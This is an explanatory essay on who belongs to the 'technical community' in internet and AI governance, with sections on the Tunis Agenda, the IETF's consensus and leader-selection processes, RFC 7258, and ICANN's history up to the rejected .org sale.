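# Who counts as the technical community in AI governance, and what authority it should hold

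## What "technical community" means and where the idea comes from

In internet governance, the "technical community" means the people and organisations that design, coordinate and operate the network's shared technical systems. It includes the engineers who write protocols (the common rules by which computers exchange data), the registries that keep the authoritative records of domain names and internet addresses, and the companies that run cables, exchange points and data centres. For twenty years, diplomats and engineers have argued over whether these people are a separate group, represented alongside governments, business and civil society, or a profession spread across those groups. A similar question arises in AI governance, where there is no settled list of who would belong.

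There are two main arguments for giving the people who keep a shared technology working a say in its rules. The first is that they can warn legislators before they order something the network cannot do, or can do only by breaking something else. The second is that some rules depend on them to take effect. Rules about internet addresses, for example, have little effect unless registries and network operators apply them, so those organisations influence the outcome whether or not they are included in making the rules. Neither argument shows that they will use their say well, or that they speak for the people who only use the network.

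### From research networks to the Tunis Agenda

The technical community is older than the institutions that now debate its role. Mark Datysgeld, a member of one of the policy councils at ICANN (the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the domain name system), traces its history in CircleID's *Decoding Internet Governance Stakeholders, Part 1*. Academic engineers built the first government-funded research networks he describes, ARPANET in the United States and CYCLADES in France, in the 1970s. On ARPANET, they circulated proposals in open memos called Requests for Comments, a practice that still shapes how engineers write internet standards. Engineers from IBM and other companies joined later through the standards bodies, and the government officials involved came mostly from technical agencies. Almost everyone, regardless of employer, was an engineer of some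 kind.

Commerce ended that in the 1990s. The Internet Society, home to many of the original engineers, worked with two UN agencies to set up a global body for technical management, but the attempt failed, and ICANN emerged afterwards as a compromise. Technical organisations still dominated ICANN. By Datysgeld's rough count, they made up two and a half of the three supporting organisations in its March 1999 bylaws.

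Governments then wanted a larger role. At the United Nations World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, the main dispute was over who should run the internet. A multilateral system would have left decisions to states. Supporters of the existing arrangements defended what people now call the multistakeholder model, in which companies, civil society organisations and engineers take part in decisions alongside governments.

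The World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) still shapes the debate. In it, governments defined internet governance as the development and application of shared principles, rules and procedures "by governments, the private sector and civil society, in their respective roles". Paragraph 35 assigns those roles. States hold policy authority as a sovereign right, the private sector has an important part in technical and economic development, and civil society matters "especially at community level". Intergovernmental and international organisations have supporting roles, the latter in technical standards. The technical community appears only in paragraph 36, where governments recognised the contribution of the academic and technical communities "within those stakeholder groups". On a plain reading, governments acknowledged the technical community's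 contribution but did not treat it as a separate stakeholder group.

The phrase about respective roles matters as much as the list, because the governments that signed the Tunis Agenda kept public policy for themselves instead of agreeing to equal footing. The Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism, an alliance of registries and domain name companies formed in 2024, nonetheless describes multistakeholder governance as all groups meeting "on an equal footing" to discuss and decide, and credits the Tunis Agenda with setting out its principles.

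### The dispute of 2023

In May 2023 the UN Secretary-General issued a policy brief on a planned Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement among member states on digital policy. In it he proposed an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to support "tripartite engagement" among states, the private sector and civil society. His reasons were mostly administrative. He argued that digital policy discussions were fragmented and irregular and that forums duplicated one another's work, so one hub should connect them. He cited precedents including the International Labour Organization, where governments, employers and workers share the seats. Under his proposal, ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes many of the internet's core protocols, would continue to support internet governance, and the new forum would not negotiate outcomes.

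The brief did not say where engineers belonged. On 19 June Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, told a European internet governance meeting that the three parts were governments, the private sector and "civil society, which includes all the actors from the technical community", along with academia. AFTLD's *Heads up*, a message on a mailing list of African domain registries, gives a longer version of the remark, in which Gill had just called the planned forum multistakeholder. He seems to have thought of the three-part scheme as a form of that model.

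The heads of three organisations that run parts of the internet's naming and numbering systems took it as an attack on the model. They were Sally Costerton, then interim head of ICANN; Paul Wilson of APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific; and John Curran of ARIN, the registry for North America. *The Global Digital Compact*, their joint blog post that August, argued that the technical community is "not part of civil society and it has never been". They reasoned that the technical community develops protocols, manages unique identifiers and maintains core infrastructure every day, and that the network would stop if these duties were neglected, while campaigning organisations have no such duties. They also cited the Tunis Agenda and the UN's 2015 ten-year review of the summit as precedents.

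The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments committed to human rights online, and its outside advisers, the FOC Advisory Network, took the same side in *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023). They feared that leaving out the group that had maintained the multistakeholder model would make it easier for states to start making decisions alone. But they also called the technical community "inherently multi stakeholder", which is hard to reconcile with the demand for a separate seat. If its members already come from companies, universities, non-profits and public agencies, a separate seat gives some of those organisations a second way to take part.

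The sharpest reply came from the Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who take part in ICANN, support its model and largely agreed with the objectors about the UN. They called the charges unwarranted. They argued that the UN has no authority over protocols, addresses or routing and no realistic prospect of getting any, so its labels for a voluntary forum change little. They also argued that placing engineers in civil society is ordinary usage, because many sociologists apply the term to everyone outside government. They thought the appeal to the Tunis Agenda was the worst of the objectors' arguments, since the agenda already has three groups and governments wrote its division of roles to keep business and civil society out of public policy. They saw national governments, with their export controls and plans to restrict encryption, as the real danger to a global internet.

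The documents partly support each side. Costerton and colleagues read paragraph 36 as making engineers "specific stakeholders", but it places them "within" other stakeholder groups, so the Internet Governance Project has the stronger reading. Costerton and colleagues are right about the 2015 review, in which member states listed the technical and academic communities alongside civil society as a separate item. By 2023 the UN therefore had two conflicting precedents.

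It is also unclear whether the objectors spoke for their whole profession. Neylon (2023), in *ICANN and Others Upset Again*, an email from the head of the domain name company Blacknight, noted that only two of the world's five regional address registries had signed. Neylon guessed that the other three probably disagreed, though they may have had other reasons for not signing. The episode shows how hard it is to say who may speak for a community that has no membership list.

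### The wording since 2024

The three-part scheme was dropped during the negotiations. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft*, the first version sent to member states, already listed "the technical and academic communities" among the partners. CIRA, the Canadian domain registry, thanked the diplomats in charge for this on behalf of a group of like-minded organisations. According to Devex's *Who will control the internet*, China and the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 countries from the global south, then proposed amendments to give governments a "leading role" in decisions about the internet.

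The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, which member states adopted in September 2024, lists the technical community separately: "Governments, the private sector, civil society, the technical community, academia" and international and regional organisations. Datysgeld credits the 2023 objection with reducing interest in change. That is plausible, though drafters could also have copied the 2015 wording.

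In 2025 the UN held WSIS+20, its twenty-year review of the summit. The coalition of registries asked the drafters to replace their description of internet governance with a sentence from the compact that includes the technical community. The drafters added the sentence but kept the old description. In paragraph 88 of the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), adopted on 17 December, member states reaffirmed the Tunis definition, with its three groups. Three paragraphs later they called for the full involvement of a longer list that includes "technical and academic communities", each "in accordance with their respective roles and responsibilities". Paragraph 105 instead uses "the technical community and academia". The document recognises the technical community by name but does not give it equal footing. CADE's *Technical Community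 Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet governance* records that the coalition welcomed the result. It had reason to, since the UN also made its Internet Governance Forum permanent.

The recognition also does not extend to AI. In the document's four paragraphs on AI governance, member states welcomed a new Global Dialogue involving "Governments and all relevant stakeholders" and noted work on an international scientific panel, but did not mention a technical community. Anyone who wants a technical community to have a seat in AI governance would have to define who belongs to it.

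### Three ways of drawing the line

The coalition of registries defines the technical community by occupation, limiting it to people who run the internet's essential systems as their "day-to-day job". Costerton and colleagues define it by institution, as organisations with specific critical roles and the communities around them. A third definition, common in everyday speech, is based on expertise and includes anyone who understands the systems well enough.

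The definitions give different results for an engineer at a large cloud company who drafts a routing protocol at the IETF and never touches a live network. On a strict reading of the occupational test, this engineer does not count as part of the technical community, but a colleague who keeps the company's name servers running does. Under the expertise test both count, and both would still count if they left for a university or a government ministry. The institutional test gives the oddest result, because the engineer counts while working in the IETF, a recognised body, but becomes a private-sector representative again when speaking for the employer. The choice of definition therefore determines whether a large company can be represented once, twice or not at all.

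None of the three is clear-cut in practice. The organisations that signed the coalition's 2025 submission include GoDaddy, a listed company; the Public Interest Registry, a non-profit; a university in Papua New Guinea; and the Korea Internet and Security Agency, a public body. Under the Tunis scheme, they would fall into different groups. They all work on names and numbers, a narrower field than the coalition's own definition covers. The coalition states that it does not represent the entire technical community.

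The members of the technical community missing from internet governance are often the most powerful. Datysgeld points out that hosting companies, content delivery networks (which store copies of websites close to their users) and cloud providers rarely appear in the internet's governance bodies. Cloudflare, a security company, handles traffic for more than 4,300 of the 10,000 most popular websites, so its decisions can determine whether a page reaches its readers. It participates little in governance, mainly in the body that writes web standards. Datysgeld attributes this to newer firms putting their business models before policy work. An occupational definition of the technical community would include these companies, while an institutional one, built around bodies from the internet's early decades, tends to miss them.

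### Five functions and four AI candidates

The label "technical community" covers so much that it helps to separate the kinds of work involved. Each of these five functions gives the people who do it a different kind of power over everyone else.

- Writing protocols. Authors of a standard shape what later engineers can build, but nobody has to adopt their text, and many standards fail for lack of users.
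- Keeping registries. A registry maintains the one authoritative record of who holds a name or an address. Two conflicting records would send traffic to the wrong place, so users cannot easily turn to a competitor.
- Operating infrastructure. A network or data centre operator can slow, refuse or cut off service.
- Testing and certifying. A laboratory or auditor checks whether a product meets a requirement. Its power depends on whether buyers or regulators insist on the result.
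- Giving expert advice. Scientists on an advisory panel can persuade, and that is all they can do.

One organisation may perform several of these functions, and arguments about the technical community often go wrong when somebody defends an organisation's role in one function by praising its work in another. For example, an engineer's excellent protocols do not justify letting the engineer's employer decide who gets connected.

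In AI, four kinds of organisation have some claim to be the technical community. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models and know them best. They also write some of the protocols that connect AI systems to other software. Evaluators, such as the non-profit METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, test models or review a developer's safety claims from outside the company. Compute providers, such as Nvidia and Amazon, supply the chips or cloud computing that others use to train and run models. Standards bodies, such as the European committees CEN and CENELEC, write agreed technical specifications through a set procedure. No organisation obviously fills the role that registries play for the internet, and there is dispute over how far the internet's arrangements suit AI at all.

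### Authority and legitimacy

Cloudflare's position is an example of de facto authority, which comes from other people's dependence on a system and isn't granted by any law or vote. Delegated authority comes from a government or a law, which can review it or take it back. For example, a garage that carries out compulsory roadworthiness tests has delegated authority, because the state licenses it, inspects it and can close it down. De facto authority is harder to remove, because the only sure way to end it is for the people who depend on the system to switch to another, and often they cannot.

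Either kind is open to capture, in which a rule-making body comes to serve the firms it should govern. A safety board that gets its money and experts from the companies it inspects may set its requirements at whatever those companies already do, even without bribery or conspiracy. Karl Auerbach, who has worked on internet policy since the 1970s, made a similar charge in a reply beneath Datysgeld's article. He wrote that "stakeholder" began as shorthand for groups with useful expertise and no vote, and that lawyers acting for commercial interests then turned it into a system of controlling seats, which left ordinary users with almost nothing. This is one participant's memory of a bitter period, but he identifies a real gap in the argument, because it does not follow from a group's expertise that the group should decide.

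Political scientists distinguish three kinds of legitimacy that could justify the technical community's power. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, the degree to which those affected have a say in decisions, from output legitimacy, the degree to which the decisions serve them. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, the degree to which the decision-making process is open, fair and accountable.

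Disputes over internet governance provide examples of each. On input, the UN General Assembly acknowledged in 2025 that lack of money, skills and connections keeps many developing countries from taking full part in digital policy. Some 94 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, against 23 per cent in low-income ones, and those still offline have an interest in how the network grows but little chance to speak about it. On throughput, the FOC Advisory Network complained that the UN Secretary-General published the 2023 brief before anyone had analysed the public submissions, and that the organisers of the consultations halved the sessions from six hours to three and did not explain how they chose speakers.

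Costerton and colleagues defended the existing model mainly by pointing to the growth in internet use, from one billion people in 2005 to more than five billion now. A badly run naming system could have prevented that growth, but cheaper phones and a great deal of private investment also contributed to it, so the figures cannot show how much of the credit belongs to the way engineers and others made decisions. They are even weaker evidence that people who still lack a connection would have made the same decisions.

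## The Internet Engineering Task Force: open participation and its limits

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that carry internet traffic, including those that move data between networks, load web pages and encrypt connections. It grew out of the ARPANET research community in 1986. It has no members, and governments have no reserved seats. Anyone can join its mailing lists, propose a standard or criticise somebody else's, and people take part as individuals even when an employer pays for their time. Somebody still has to decide whose objections count and who leads, even though this openness seems to avoid the question of who belongs to the technical community. A small share of the participants also do much of the work.

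### From draft to standard

A proposal starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit. To become a standard, it normally has to be adopted by a working group, made up of volunteers who deal with one technical problem, mostly by email. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022), a study of two decades of IETF records, estimates that working groups adopt about 20 per cent of drafts and that about three-quarters of those reach publication. The group revises the text, often over several rounds, until its chair judges that there is rough consensus. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, the senior engineers who manage the process, then gives final approval, and the document is published as an RFC, in the series that began with the ARPANET memos. Some RFCs are standards, while others only offer information or set out the IETF's own procedures.

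The phrase "rough consensus" comes from a 1992 talk in which the engineer David Clark said the IETF rejects "kings, presidents and voting". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how it should work. The chair asks whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why. The group must then address each objection by changing the text or giving a reason not to. If the chair finds that the group has properly considered an objection and has good reason to proceed, there is rough consensus even if the objector is still unhappy.

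The number of supporters therefore matters less than it would in a vote. In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred people support a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In another, an engineer whose favourite algorithm has lost the argument recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to post messages in its favour. If the chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply, the chair may find rough consensus for the original choice, although only about five active participants support it.

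At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an option. Resnick recommends humming as a way to start a discussion, since it shows roughly where the serious objections lie without producing a count that people might mistake for a result. A binding vote would be hard to hold because, without a list of members, nobody could say who was entitled to vote. The lack of such a list also made it hard in 2023 to say who could speak for the technical community.

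All this gives the chair wide discretion. Participants can appeal, but engineers have disagreed about what the chair is supposed to be judging. The IETF's 1994 rules described rough consensus as the "dominant view" of the group, and later guidance added that 51 per cent was too little and 99 per cent more than enough. One reader of Resnick's draft complained, in *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013), that it offered "fundamental enhancements" to existing practice while claiming to clarify it. In the published version, Resnick acknowledged that his account differed from earlier descriptions and that many current practices did not live up to it. The document is only informational, so chairs do not have to follow it, and two conscientious chairs could reach different decisions after the same discussion.

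### Voluntary standards and the defeat of OSI

Most internet standards are voluntary, as the essay series *The Nature of Internet Standards* points out. Their power comes from how many others use them. An email program that ignores the common mail protocol cannot exchange messages with programs that follow it, so the disadvantage of ignoring the protocol grows with each new adopter. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), which compares internet protocols with newer ones for AI agents, concludes that whoever controls a specification has significant power over everyone who builds on it, even without formal authority. The IETF has this kind of de facto authority, as Cloudflare does over web traffic, but the IETF cannot cut anybody off.

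The same effect works against the IETF when it tries to replace a protocol already in use. It standardised HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's main protocol, in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted form by default. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the eventual change to free security certificates, browser warnings and a US government order covering federal websites. IPv6, the 1998 replacement for the internet's addressing system, still reaches only about half of users. The IETF can publish a better protocol, but others have to do the work of switching to it, and sometimes a government has to require them to.

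The most important contest over adoption took place in the 1980s. TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that still carries internet traffic, competed with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards from the International Organization for Standardization and the body that coordinated the world's telephone networks. OSI had the support of the European Community, national telephone administrations and big manufacturers, including IBM. Its committees of national delegations tried to write complete specifications before anyone had built working versions. They had to reconcile so many interests that the specifications became very complex, and engineers found it hard to make separate implementations work together. TCP/IP's designers tested their specifications in use and revised them as they went.

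By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were arranging their own work by email over TCP/IP. The growth of the web then made TCP/IP practically impossible to displace, and American and European requirements to use OSI faded. A few pieces of OSI survived, including the format of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

This was only partly a victory of open volunteers over governments. The US Department of Defense paid for the development of TCP/IP, and ARPANET permanently disabled the older protocol on 1 January 1983, so its users had to switch. OSI was arguably the more representative project. The book that ends with the chapter *Open Standards and an Open World* (2014) has chapters on the "limits of democratic design" in open systems and on the internet and the "advantages of autocratic design". The episode is good evidence that working software and a growing number of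 users can beat official endorsement, but weaker evidence for open participation, since TCP/IP was already running before the IETF existed.

### Choosing and removing the leaders

The IETF has no members to vote in ordinary elections, so it uses a lottery to decide who picks its leaders. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, 2020) sets out the current rules, and *Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) sets new eligibility criteria. Each year a random draw selects the ten voting members of a Nominating Committee from a pool of volunteers. The committee proposes one candidate for each open post on the steering group and on the Internet Architecture Board, which looks after long-term technical direction. It also fills some seats on the bodies that manage the IETF's money and intellectual property.

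A volunteer must have attended three of the last five meetings (in person or online), served as a working group chair or secretary in the past three years, or written at least two RFCs in the past five years. Current leaders cannot volunteer. No more than two voting members may have the same primary affiliation, which usually means the same employer. Leaders on the steering group and the architecture board serve terms of at least two years, with no limit on reappointment, and about half the posts come up for appointment each year.

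The limit on employers matters more than it may seem. If 40 of 200 volunteers work for one company, a random draw of ten without the limit would give that company two seats on average, but individual draws vary a lot. The chance that it gets exactly k seats is the number of ways to choose k of its 40 volunteers and 10 − k of the other 160, divided by the number of ways to choose any ten of the 200.

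| Seats for the company | Plain draw | With the limit of two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| One | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| Two | 31.0% | 63.0% |
| Three or more | 32.1% | 0% |
| Average number of seats | 2.0 | 1.5 |

In nearly a third of draws without the limit, then, the company would get three or more seats, though it would win a majority of six only about once in 200 draws. With the limit, once the company reaches it, the committee's chair skips any further employees of that company and continues down the random list. Each of the company's volunteers then has a 3.8 per cent chance of a seat, against 5.3 per cent for everyone else, so the rule makes individuals' chances somewhat less equal to prevent any one employer from having too much weight.

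A third seat for one employer would matter most in a recall. Twenty people who qualify for the Nominating Committee, again with at most two from any employer, can petition to remove a leader. The president of the Internet Society then appoints a chair for a recall committee but may not judge the request. A new random draw, under the same rules as the Nominating Committee's, picks the ten voters, and removal needs three-quarters of the votes cast. If all ten vote, removal takes eight votes, so three employees of one company could protect a colleague by voting together, but two could not.

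Duke also considered how somebody might deliberately take over the committee. Without the limit, a company competing against 300 legitimate volunteers would need 365 of its own for an even chance of six seats. With the limit, at least three organisations would have to work together, and they would need more volunteers between them. But the IETF does not routinely check affiliations, so a company could evade the limit by funding people who officially work elsewhere. Since online attendance began to count, one person could also qualify under several names. Duke argues that a sudden surge of unfamiliar volunteers would be noticeable, and that the leadership would have time to investigate because attending three meetings takes about eight months.

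The lottery also leaves existing leaders with some control over appointments. The Internet Society's president appoints the committee's chair, who has no vote on candidates. The architecture board must confirm nominees for the steering group, and the Internet Society's trustees must confirm nominees for the architecture board, so existing leaders can reject newcomers. Deliberations are confidential and the rules discourage campaigning, which protects candid discussion but makes it hard for outsiders to see why one candidate won. Only people with a record of participation can serve on the committee or sign a recall petition. Duke calls it a basic principle that "the community should govern itself". That is a reasonable rule for a group of engineers, but it leaves out the billions of people who use what the engineers design.

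### Declaring surveillance an attack

The IETF made one of its most openly political decisions after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about the agency's mass surveillance in 2013. Participants discussed a response at a meeting in Vancouver that November and then on mailing lists. In May 2014 the IETF published the result as RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014). It classes the indiscriminate, large-scale collection of communications or their metadata as an attack on privacy, and commits the IETF, where it can, to designing protocols that make such monitoring much more expensive or impossible.

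This places a fairly light duty on engineers. Anyone developing a specification must be able to explain, if asked, whether pervasive monitoring is relevant to it and how they have taken it into account. They do not have to add a section on monitoring to every document.

Farrell and Tschofenig presented the decision as a technical assessment. They argued that an intelligence agency, an advertising company and a criminal can all use the same methods to collect traffic, and a protocol cannot distinguish between them. A design that keeps out the worst of them will also keep out the rest, so the motive for the monitoring makes no difference to the design. The point about shared methods is technically sound, but the conclusion also depends on a judgement that privacy should win when protection against criminals also makes mass surveillance by states harder. A government might reasonably make the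 opposite judgement. The engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2014) was more direct, calling the document excellent and entirely political in *RFC 7258 : Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*.

Farrell and Tschofenig reported "strong agreement" and named no opponents. They did make concessions to network operators, who inspect traffic to manage it and scan messages for spam. They wrote that making networks unmanageable would be unacceptable, and that a balance would emerge as real conflicts came up. Some of the resistance likely came from these operators. Parliaments normally publish who voted against a measure, but a consensus document doesn't list who disagreed, so anyone who wants to know has to search the mailing list archives.

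The Register's *IETF plans to NSA-proof all future internet protocols* (2014) predicted that the task would be large, because nearly every layer of the internet's protocols dated from a more trusting time. Khare and colleagues found that cryptography became a more prominent topic on the IETF's mailing lists, which they linked to the Snowden leaks. The IETF has since standardised DNS over HTTPS, which encrypts the requests that computers make to look up domain names. The RFC's effect is hard to separate from that of the leaks, which alarmed companies and users as well as engineers. Farrell and Tschofenig acknowledged that the IETF does not control whether anyone deploys its protocols, and the federal order that helped to spread HTTPS came from the government whose surveillance had prompted the RFC.

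### Unequal influence

Khare and colleagues give the best measure of how unevenly influence is spread. They collected 2.1 million emails sent to public IETF lists between 2000 and 2019, together with records of almost 33,000 drafts. They built a network for each period, linking two people whenever one had replied to the other. Their measure of influence, betweenness centrality, is high for a person who lies on many of the shortest chains of replies between other people. Between 2010 and 2019, the top 10 per cent of participants on this measure wrote 32 to 42 per cent of the drafts, depending on the year. They also sent about 44 per cent of all emails.

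The figure refers to drafts, most of which never become standards, and to a tenth of everyone active on the lists, many of whom never try to write a draft. Causation may also run both ways, because people who write drafts get replies about them and so become more central in the network. Still, influence seems to help, since drafts with a highly connected author were more likely to be adopted, as were drafts with an author from Cisco, AT&T or Juniper. But experienced authors may simply write better drafts. The network has also become less dependent on a few people. In the early 2000s, removing about the top 5 per cent of participants would have cut its largest connected group by more than half. By 2015 to 2019, the same effect would have required removing about 15 per cent.

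The more serious concern is that a few companies employ many of these people. Of the 915 most influential authors in 2015 to 2019, 342 worked for ten organisations, about 253 of them for the equipment makers Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson and Juniper. Bucknall and colleagues report that some critics call this corporate capture, because companies can pay staff to work on standards full-time while a charity or a small firm may struggle to send anyone.

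Defenders can reply that there are no votes for companies to buy, that Resnick's method discounts the number of people on each side, and that many of the people who understand large networks work for the companies that build them. Competitors also check one another. Khare and colleagues counted 3,083 drafts with authors from more than one organisation in 2015 to 2019, up from 772 in 2000 to 2004. Company pay does not prove capture either, since Resnick worked for Qualcomm and Duke for Google when they wrote about protecting the IETF from vote-stuffing and takeover. These are good answers to the charge that one company could force a standard through, but they are weaker on the question of which problems get attention. Doty (2021), in *Analyzing IETF Data*, observed that employers influence where resources go. The limit of two people per employer applies to the committee that picks leaders,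 but not to draft authors.

Corinne Cath, an anthropologist who has studied the IETF since her doctorate, argues that its culture excludes people despite its open rules. In *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally*, Cath (2026) found through fieldwork inside the organisation that its confrontational way of working systematically disadvantages women and people without commercial backing. Cath now works for the human rights group ARTICLE 19, so she has a stake in how easily campaigners can take part, but her finding fits what is known about the process. Rough consensus depends on people raising objections and defending them, sometimes for months, against colleagues who know the subject and each other well.

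The IETF's defenders can partly reply by citing its own documents. Resnick insists that a chair must address a substantive objection even if the person who raised it has given up or left, and that conceding from exhaustion is not agreement. Duke's eligibility rules also help people who cannot afford to travel, because online attendance now counts towards a place in the lottery, and the IETF has historically offered it free to those who need it. But a chair can weigh only the objections that people raise, and those whom the culture has driven away, or who never came, will not raise any. Some in the technical community accept that openness is not enough, as the title of APNIC's *Openness in internet standards necessary but insufficient* (2024) indicates.

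## ICANN and the regional registries: control of names and numbers

Every domain name lookup ultimately depends on one file, the root zone, which lists every top-level domain (an ending such as .org or .ru) and the servers responsible for it. The internet's root servers all publish copies of this file. To find a site ending in .org, a computer queries a root server for the machines that hold the .org records, then queries those machines for the particular name. Internet addresses also come from a single pool. ICANN runs it and supplies large blocks to five regional registries, which allocate smaller blocks to the organisations that run networks.

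If two root zones listed different servers for .org, the same link would take some readers to one site and others to another. An engineer who dislikes an IETF standard can write a competing one and both can coexist, but a competing registry makes names unreliable, so almost everyone uses the established one. The organization that runs it can therefore refuse to register a particular holder or delete their entry, leaving them without a workable alternative. The IETF has no comparable power.

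A registry doesn't carry traffic, so it has power only while the operators who do rely on its records. Root server operators decide where to copy the root zone file from, and network operators decide which address records to trust.

### Postel's email

For much of the internet's early history, the computer scientist Jon Postel kept these records at the University of Southern California under US government research contracts. His operation was called the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). By 1998, a company called Network Solutions registered most names under a government contract. It also ran the "A" root server, from which the 12 other root servers copied their data.

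On 28 January 1998, Postel asked operators of the other root servers to copy the root zone from IANA's machine instead of Network Solutions'. In the message, reproduced in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?* (Simon, 2002), he called the change a "small step" towards IANA editing and publishing the root itself. IANA's file would be an exact copy of Network Solutions', so users would notice nothing.

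Accounts differ on how many operators agreed. Tech Monitor reported at the time that Postel had switched five of the 12, while a later recollection in the mailing list thread *Jon Postel's papers* puts the number at more than half of the root servers. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Remembering Jon Postel* (2012) says he emailed eight organisations and all complied. On any of these counts, a large part of the root moved because the operators trusted Postel.

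According to the recollection in the thread, one operator, possibly the US Army, alerted Network Solutions, which complained to Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy. Around 30 January, Magaziner had an angry phone call with Postel and the university's lawyers. He was milder in public, and Tech Monitor quoted his view that IANA was within its rights to run such a test. But Becky Burr, a Commerce Department official, was "very concerned" that Postel had consulted nobody in government, according to an Associated Press quotation preserved in *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (Donelan, 2003). On 3 February Postel told the operators that the "test" was complete and asked them to go back to the A server.

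People who knew Postel still disagree about what he was doing. The engineer Dave Crocker believed that Postel feared Network Solutions might "go rogue" and wanted to check that the other operators could route around it. Carpenter (2025), in *Jon Postel's papers*, remembers him as someone who did not make power plays. Simon, who interviewed Magaziner, argues that the act was fundamentally political. Magaziner told him that Postel had suggested the word "test" during the phone call, to save face. The first email supports Simon's view, since it does not mention a test or any plan to switch back. But it does not settle what Postel wanted, and he may well have thought he was protecting the network.

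Postel could move much of the root with an email, but the government could get the change reversed by phone. That October, the Commerce Department put its authority in writing by amending its agreement with Network Solutions to require written direction from an official before the company changed the root zone. Control of the root, which had rested on trust in Postel, became authority delegated by the US government.

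### ICANN's founding and the powers of 2016

The government did not want to run the system permanently, so in a policy paper of June 1998 it invited the private sector to form a non-profit corporation to take over. ICANN was incorporated in California on 30 September. Postel had worked on its bylaws and expected to be its chief technical officer, but he died two weeks later. The Commerce Department planned to give up its role within about two years, but took 18. During that time, ICANN coordinated the system under contract, and officials in Washington authorised each change to the root.

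The arrangement annoyed other governments, especially after the Snowden leaks of 2013. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. Four US states sued to prevent this but lost in a Texas court, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

Someone other than the US government now had to be able to discipline ICANN's board, and the new bylaws gave that power to five groups acting together, known as the Empowered Community. The groups represent the address registries, the generic domain names (such as .com and .org), the country-code domains, individual internet users and governments.

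| Power | Support it needs |
|---|---|
| Reject a budget, operating plan or strategic plan | Four groups in favour, no more than one against |
| Recall the whole board | Four groups in favour, no more than one against |
| Remove a director whom the nominating committee chose | Three groups in favour, no more than one against |
| Remove a director whom one of the groups chose | Three-quarters of that group |
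| Reject an ordinary change to the bylaws | Three groups in favour, no more than one against |
| Approve a change to the fundamental bylaws | Three groups in favour, no more than one against |

Any two groups can block any of these by voting against it, except the removal of another group's own director. To block a full recall or the rejection of a budget, they need only abstain. Governments lose their vote when the other groups challenge a board decision that followed the governments' own advice. If a budget is rejected, ICANN keeps running on a caretaker budget in the meantime. The address registries have a further safeguard in a separate contract, which lets them move the central number records to another operator if ICANN does the work badly.

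These powers are stronger than those most companies' customers have, but they are awkward to use. Removing the board would itself be a crisis. The groups routinely use their powers for approvals. In July 2026, for example, the address community gave its decision on changes to two articles of the fundamental bylaws, listed in LACNIC's *Announcements 2026* (2026). The five groups consist largely of people who already take part in ICANN. A person who owns a single .org name has a say only by joining one of them, which takes time and requires learning ICANN's acronyms.

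### Who pays ICANN, and the sale of .org

Nearly all of ICANN's income comes from the companies it has contracts with. Registries such as Verisign, which runs .com, pay a fee for each name registered or renewed, and so do registrars, the retailers that sell names to the public. ICANN also charges applicants for new top-level domains, at $227,000 each in the round that opened in 2026. It therefore earns more when the industry sells more names. The registrars' contract also requires ICANN's per-name charges on them to be approved by registrars that together pay two-thirds of the total. Registries and registrars also have seats in the body that writes policy for generic domains, and staff move between ICANN and the industry.

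An advantage of the fees is that ICANN does not rely on any government for money. They are also set by formula, so a single company cannot easily buy a favour by offering to pay more. But if the whole industry dislikes a rule, such as a costly duty to investigate abusive names, ICANN has a financial reason to be lenient, which leaves it open to capture.

The proposed sale of .org tested some of the checks on ICANN. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org, to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). A former ICANN chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, was advising Ethos. A few months before the deal, ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices, although nearly all of more than 3,000 public comments opposed this. Charities and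 campaign groups expected a profit-making owner to raise prices.

ICANN's contract with the registry required ICANN's consent to a change of control. ICANN at first played this down, and Silicon UK's *ICANN Halts .Org Sale To Private Equity Group* quotes its position in December 2019 that it "does not have the authority" to act on the matter. But the resolution in ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* lists three requests for information. The last was made on 3 April 2020, and the registry responded to it with an updated set of public interest commitments. That month Xavier Becerra, the attorney general of California, pressed ICANN to refuse, as iTnews' *ICANN nixes ISOC .org deal with private equity firm Ethos Capital* reports.

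On 30 April, ICANN's board withheld consent. It cited "unacceptable uncertainty" over the future of a registry with about 10.5 million names, which would have changed from a non-profit into a company with $360 million of debt. Ethos called the refusal a dangerous precedent. Domain Name Wire noted that the registry could apply again if a Pennsylvania court approved its conversion.

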